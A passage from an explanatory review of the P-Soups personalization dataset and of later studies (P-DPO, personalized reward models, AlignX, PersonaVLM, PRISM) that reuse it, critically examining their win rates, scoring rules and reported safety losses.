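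The researchers also tested how easily each method could adapt to new preferences. They added sassy and sarcastic styles to the friendly and unfriendly ones, which raised the number of combinations to 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. With GPT-4 as the only judge, P-Soups with two added policies beat a retrained P-MORL in 59.06% of comparisons that did not end in a tie.

This lead is much larger than the one in the eight-combination test. P-Soups was nine points above an even split, and the standard error would be about two points if ties were about as common as before. Even if the standard error were doubled to allow for repeated prompts, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a lead this large.

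However, the paper doesn't report whether P-MORL was trained for longer to cover the extra combinations. If the number of training examples stayed the same, P-MORL would have trained on each combination half as often, and longer training might have narrowed the gap. Human judgments would have been especially useful here because, in the smaller test, crowdworkers ranked these two methods in the opposite order from GPT-4.

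### GPT-4 as both labeller and judge

GPT-4 labelled the comparisons that trained the reward models and then judged the finished policies. If its judgments are biased in ways that people's aren't, such as towards certain phrasing, a policy could learn that bias in training and score higher for it in the test.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this kind of bias. They trained pairs of models, each on data from one of two language models, then had both language models judge the pair. Their score measures how much each judge favours its own student, the model trained on its data. If each judge gave its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gave that student 40%, the score would be 20%.

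For students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the score averaged 23.6% when the students imitated answers written by the judge. It averaged 5.2% when the judge had only chosen between answers from another source, which is closer to GPT-4's role in P-Soups. The bias was stronger in smaller student models and on questions with more than one good answer. Both conditions apply to P-Soups, so its score might be somewhat higher than 5.2%.

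The crowdworkers' judgements are a check on GPT-4's, because the crowdworkers had no part in labelling the training data. If GPT-4 favoured models trained on its own choices, those models should have beaten the unmodified model more often with GPT-4 judging than with people judging. Instead, P-Soups won about 60% of the time with GPT-4 and 61% with the crowdworkers, while MT won 57% and 67%. This kind of bias therefore doesn't seem to explain the gains over the unmodified model.

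It is also a less likely explanation for the ranking of P-Soups, P-MORL and MT, because all three learned from GPT-4's choices. But they learned in different ways, so one of them could have picked up more of GPT-4's own preferences than the others.

### Accuracy

Neither GPT-4 nor the crowdworkers scored whether an answer was true. The paper's sample answers to "Is a banana a fruit or a herb" show why this matters. A good answer would mention both that the banana is a fruit and that the plant it grows on is a very large herb. Jang and colleagues print one P-Soups answer for each of the 16 combinations, and the one for the expert, informative and friendly user largely gets this right.

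Many of the others don't. The elementary, informative and unfriendly answer calls the banana a fruit, then says it isn't one "in the traditional sense" because it has no seeds. The elementary, informative and sassy answer claims that the ancient Greeks and Romans used bananas to send love letters. The expert, concise and unfriendly answer offers to recommend publications on the topic from a machine-learning journal.

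The answer for the expert, informative and unfriendly user is the most relevant to how the test worked. It places the banana in a "phytogenetic classification scheme", calls it "paraphyletic with respect to the genus Musa" and concludes that it is a herbaceous perennial "rather than a fruit". The conclusion is wrong and the reasoning is close to meaningless. But a judge asked to choose the answer that only a PhD student in the field could understand might well pick this one, because it is so hard to follow.

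## How later research has used the P-Soups dataset

Jang and colleagues collected their comparisons to train reward models, but later researchers have mostly used them to test personalization. They give a model a prompt, two answers and some evidence about a user, then check whether it picks the answer that user prefers. In the original evaluation, each method generated its own answers, and GPT-4 or a crowdworker compared them. Choosing an answer is easier to score because the dataset already records the right choice, but it takes a different skill from writing one. For example, a model may recognize the simpler of two explanations of sarcoidosis but be unable to write one that a child could follow.

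### Six preferences as six users

Li and colleagues stayed close to the original test, since their models also wrote answers for GPT-4 to judge. They treated each of the six preferences as one user. Unlike the original models, theirs had to learn what that user liked from recorded choices alone, without a description such as "concise and to the point".

Their method, P-DPO, is a personalized form of DPO. Each user gets a set of trained vectors, ten tokens long, which the model processes before the prompt. These vectors combine a part shared by all users with a part specific to that user. Training gives equal weight to predicting a user's choices with the combined vectors and with the shared part alone, so the model has a default for new users.

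Li and colleagues trained Tulu-7B this way and compared its answers with those of three other models on 50 Koala prompts. The table gives P-DPO's win rates.

| User's preference | Against unmodified Tulu-7B | Against ordinary DPO on everyone's choices | Against Tulu-7B told the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's level | 92% | 96% | 73% |
| PhD level | 86% | 87% | 74% |
| Concise | 100% | 100% | 90% |
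| Informative | 60% | 63% | 48% |
| Friendly | 96% | 100% | 59% |
| Unfriendly | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Average | 89% | 91% | 70% |

Ordinary DPO on the pooled choices seems not to have helped these users, since P-DPO beat that model about as easily as it beat the unmodified one. P-DPO also usually beat a model that had the preference in its prompt, so training a small model on thousands of choices usually worked better than giving it a one-sentence instruction. The user who wanted informative answers gained least in every column. Tulu-7B's answers may already have been fairly detailed, which would also explain the perfect scores for the concise user.

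The 70% average and the 55% that P-Soups scored against preference prompting come from different tasks. Each of these users holds one preference, while the original eight users each hold three that the model must satisfy together. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with parameter merging. *FaST*, a 2025 paper on personalizing models with little data per user, keeps the eight combined profiles, but its ELIP dataset replaces the original prompts with more open-ended ones.

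### How much the users disagree

Dong and colleagues compared eight reward-modelling methods on three datasets and measured how much the users in each disagreed. The datasets were P-Soups, again with six users; TL;DR, which contains human choices between summaries of Reddit posts; and Personal-LLM, which simulates its users with eight existing reward models.

| | P-Soups | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
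| Comparisons | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Users | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often a majority vote matches each user | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

The five human annotators in TL;DR agreed unanimously on about half the pairs, and a majority vote among them predicts each annotator's choice more than 80% of the time, which leaves little for personalization to add. In P-Soups, a majority vote predicts each user's choice only slightly better than chance. This makes P-Soups a sensitive test of personalization, because a method that ignores the user cannot do well on it.

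P-Soups also has no minority in the usual sense, because the majority vote matches all six users' preferences about equally badly. It therefore can't be used to test whether a method that does well on average does poorly for a minority user. Personal-LLM has one such user, whom the majority vote matches only 33% of the time. For that user, a separate reward model reached 71% accuracy, while the method with the best average across all users reached 57%.

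The disagreement figures are hard to reconcile with how Jang and colleagues describe the data. They write that both answers in a pair labelled by GPT-4 are meant to satisfy the same preference. In that case, only one simulated user would have judged each pair, so there would be no disagreement to count. The released files may instead reuse the same pairs, such as a simple answer and a technical one, with opposite labels for users with opposed preferences.

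### Which methods learned the preferences

Dong and colleagues trained each method on up to 50,000 P-Soups comparisons and measured how often it picked the right answer. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | What it uses to identify the user's preference | 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | Nothing; no training on this data | 51% | 51% | 51% |
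| Pooled reward model | Nothing; trained on everyone's choices | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| Retrieval | Three of the user's past choices on similar prompts | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Conditional reward model | A user ID in the prompt | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Group preference optimization (GPO) | A small network that learns from a few examples | 49% | 50% | 51% |
| Variational preference learning | A compressed code for the user's past choices | 57% | 54% | 62% |
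| Individual reward models | A separate model for each user | 74% | 79% | 80% |
| Personalized reward model | Trained vectors for each user, as in P-DPO | 55% | 83% | 86% |

The paper's headline result, that methods can differ by 36% when users strongly disagree, comes from P-Soups. The 36% is the difference in percentage points between the personalized model's 86% and the conditional model's 50%. On TL;DR, the gap between the two models was only seven points.

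The conditional and personalized models both receive the user's identity, so the difference between them is how they use it. The conditional model gets an ID in the prompt, an arbitrary label that it never learned to connect with a preference. The personalized model has vectors that can change freely in training until they help predict the user's choices. But it needed plenty of data to do this. With 1,000 comparisons, or about 170 per user, it barely beat guessing, while the individual models were already right 74% of the time. The individual models' success with so little data suggests that the six preferences have obvious effects on the text, such as its length or tone.

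A method that scores poorly on P-Soups can still work well on other datasets. GPO never did better than chance on P-Soups, but it was the best method for adapting to new users on Personal-LLM. With 30 comparisons from each new user, it reached 83% accuracy there, close to the 85% reached by models trained on a user's full data.

### The loss of safety and reasoning

Training a reward model on one person's taste might make it worse at judging other things. To measure this, Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, a test made of answer pairs in which one is clearly better, and trained it further on each dataset.

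| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| Individual models, TL;DR | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |
| Individual models, Personal-LLM | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |
| Individual models, P-Soups | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| Pooled model, P-Soups | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |

The paper's abstract warns that personalization can introduce "up to 20% safety misalignment", but that figure does not match the published results for individual models. Their largest loss, which came from P-Soups, was 20 points on ordinary chat. They lost ten points on safety and seven on reasoning.

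Dong and colleagues call these losses a "personalization tax", but the pooled model in the last row of the table lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning without any personalization. The P-Soups labels themselves therefore seem to harm a reward model however it is trained on them, and giving each user a separate model reduced the harm. Some loss is unsurprising, as it was in Jang and colleagues' own test of general helpfulness. RewardBench also tests only reward models, so these results do not show that a chatbot trained with them would behave less safely.

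### The 1,800-case version

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, turned P-Soups into a smaller benchmark with 300 cases for each of the six preferences. The model has to infer the preference, which is never stated, from four other response pairs in which the same user's choice is marked.

Li, Guan and colleagues used P-Soups as an outside test for AlignX, their dataset of 1.3 million examples, most of them built from Reddit discussions. AlignX describes users along 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness and interest in cars. The researchers treat the three P-Soups dimensions as new to their models, although one of the 90 is a preference for concise or detailed communication.

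They trained two versions of a model called AlignXpert. The in-context version reads the user's past choices directly. The preference-bridged version reads a list of likes and dislikes that a second model produces from those choices. The table shows their accuracy after training on 7% of AlignX, beside that of three general models given the same four examples.

| Model | Expertise | Informativeness | Style |
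|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 57% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 44% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| AlignXpert, in-context | 85% | 61% | 84% |
| AlignXpert, preference-bridged | 85% | 66% | 79% |

With the full training set, the in-context version's overall score fell from 77% to 63%, while the preference-bridged version's rose from 77% to 82%. Li, Guan and colleagues conclude that the in-context version overfitted to patterns in AlignX.

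These percentages do not measure how often a model picks the right answer. A case counts as correct if

log π(y₊) − log π(y₋) > log π_ref(y₊) − log π_ref(y₋)

Here y₊ is the answer the user prefers, y₋ is the one they rejected, π is the model under test and π_ref is a reference model, Llama-3.1-8B. If the tested model's margin is −5 and the reference model's is −8, the case counts as correct even though both models are more likely to write the rejected answer. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 22% therefore means that its margin was higher than Llama-3.1-8B's in only 22% of cases, so the 50% expected from random guessing is not the right baseline.

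### Scores below chance

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaVLM*, also report results on 1,800 P-Soups cases, 600 for each dimension. They cite only the original paper for the benchmark, but their cases almost certainly come from AlignX. The totals match, they use AlignX's term "Pair-wise Comparative Feedback" for the example choices, and they list P-Soups and the AlignX test set together when comparing benchmarks.

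Their scoring rule is simpler. The model chooses between two answers, one that fits the user's profile and one that doesn't, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Expertise | Informativeness | Style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.00% | 49.34% | 23.00% | 37.11% |
| InternVL3-38B | 52.80% | 53.30% | 32.83% | 46.32% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.67% | 54.60% | 35.16% | 47.14% |
| PersonaVLM | 51.16% | 53.65% | 44.00% | 49.60% |

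PersonaVLM is an assistant built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that remembers past conversations and estimates the user's personality traits. Nie and colleagues cite its first place here as evidence of robust alignment with users' personalities. It scored much higher than the model it was built from, but its overall score of 49.60% is indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing, since the standard error with 1,800 cases is about 1.2 points.

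Random guessing doesn't explain the 23% on style, because it would almost never produce a score that low over 600 cases. The model must have consistently favoured the wrong answers. If the style cases are split evenly between friendly and unfriendly users, as in AlignX, the politeness that developers train into chatbots can't fully explain this. A model that always chose the friendlier answer would get every friendly user right and every unfriendly user wrong, for a score of 50%. A score of 23% means 138 correct answers, so even if all of them were for friendly users, the model was right for only 46% of those 300 users.

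An experiment by Li, Guan and colleagues suggests that general models mostly make little use of the examples of a user's past choices. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in both the examples and the test pair, so a model that followed the examples should have reversed its ranking of the two test answers. Qwen2.5-7B did so in only 5% of cases. Its score rose from 35% to 64%, almost exactly what it would have been if the model's rankings had never changed. The two AlignXpert models reversed their rankings in about 60% of cases.

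If users with opposite preferences judge the same pairs, a model's fixed tastes alone can't produce such a low score, because every loss with one user would be a gain with the other. The low scores are therefore evidence against the dataset reusing pairs with opposite labels. Many of the rejected answers may be written in an ordinary assistant's tone, while the preferred ones may be exaggeratedly jokey or rude. A model that favors the ordinary tone would then fail both friendly and unfriendly users. Neither paper gives separate results for these two groups, which would help to test this explanation.

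Li, Guan and colleagues also asked some larger models to choose directly between the two answers. DeepSeek-R1 was right 69% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 48%, even though an earlier version of GPT-4 had supplied the original labels. That earlier version was given the preference in its instructions, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had to infer it from four examples. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are a poor guide to how hard the benchmark would be for current systems.

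GPT-4 Turbo's result also weakens another finding in the same paper. The researchers had models write new answers to P-Soups prompts and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge which answers better suited the user, again based on the user's past choices. It chose the in-context AlignXpert's answers over Llama-3.1-8B's 68% of the time. But because GPT-4 Turbo could not identify users' recorded preferences from such examples, its judgments are poor evidence that the new answers satisfy those preferences.

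### Personalization and pluralism

P-Soups belongs to the field of pluralistic alignment, which studies how AI systems can serve people whose values and preferences differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes several goals for such systems. A model might present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, take on a particular perspective when asked, or give different answers in the same proportions as some population would. The P-Soups method pursues the second goal, which Sorensen and colleagues call steerability, because it adjusts to the preference a user states.

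Most of the later tests concern an earlier step, using past choices to work out what a user wants. None of this work shows whether a model represents a population, because the six preferences don't correspond to known groups of people and the dataset gives them roughly equal weight.

The dataset also leaves open which preferences a system should serve. Dong and colleagues warn that personalized models could create filter bubbles, reinforce biases and deepen political polarization. Li, Guan and colleagues propose screening users' behaviour before inferring preferences from it, then checking that the inferred preferences don't encourage harm. Someone would still have to decide what counts as harm, and preferences like those in P-Soups, such as for concise or detailed answers, give little guidance on that.

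PRISM, the dataset of conversations with 1,500 real people, is closer than P-Soups to the problem of personalizing deployed systems. It has 8,011 conversations, about five per person, while P-Soups has about 8,900 comparisons for each simulated user. Dong and colleagues consider PRISM too small to model individual annotators well.

PRISM's participants also disagree less sharply. Li, Guan and colleagues inspected the PRISM comparisons and found that most reflected widely shared values, such as friendliness and empathy. GPT-4 Turbo chose the preferred answer 83% of the time on PRISM, compared with 48% on P-Soups. A model can therefore do well on PRISM while inferring much less about each person's preferences.

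P-DPO's advantage was smaller on PRISM too. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared it with ordinary DPO on 76 conversation turns from 20 users, and its three main versions won between 62% and 66% of the time, compared with an average of 91% on P-Soups. Part of the drop occurred because the ordinary model was stronger on PRISM, where it also received each participant's background and stated preferences. The researchers also counted ties as wins for both sides, which raised the PRISM win rates. GPT-4o chose the winners by playing the part of each participant, so the participants themselves did not rate the new answers.
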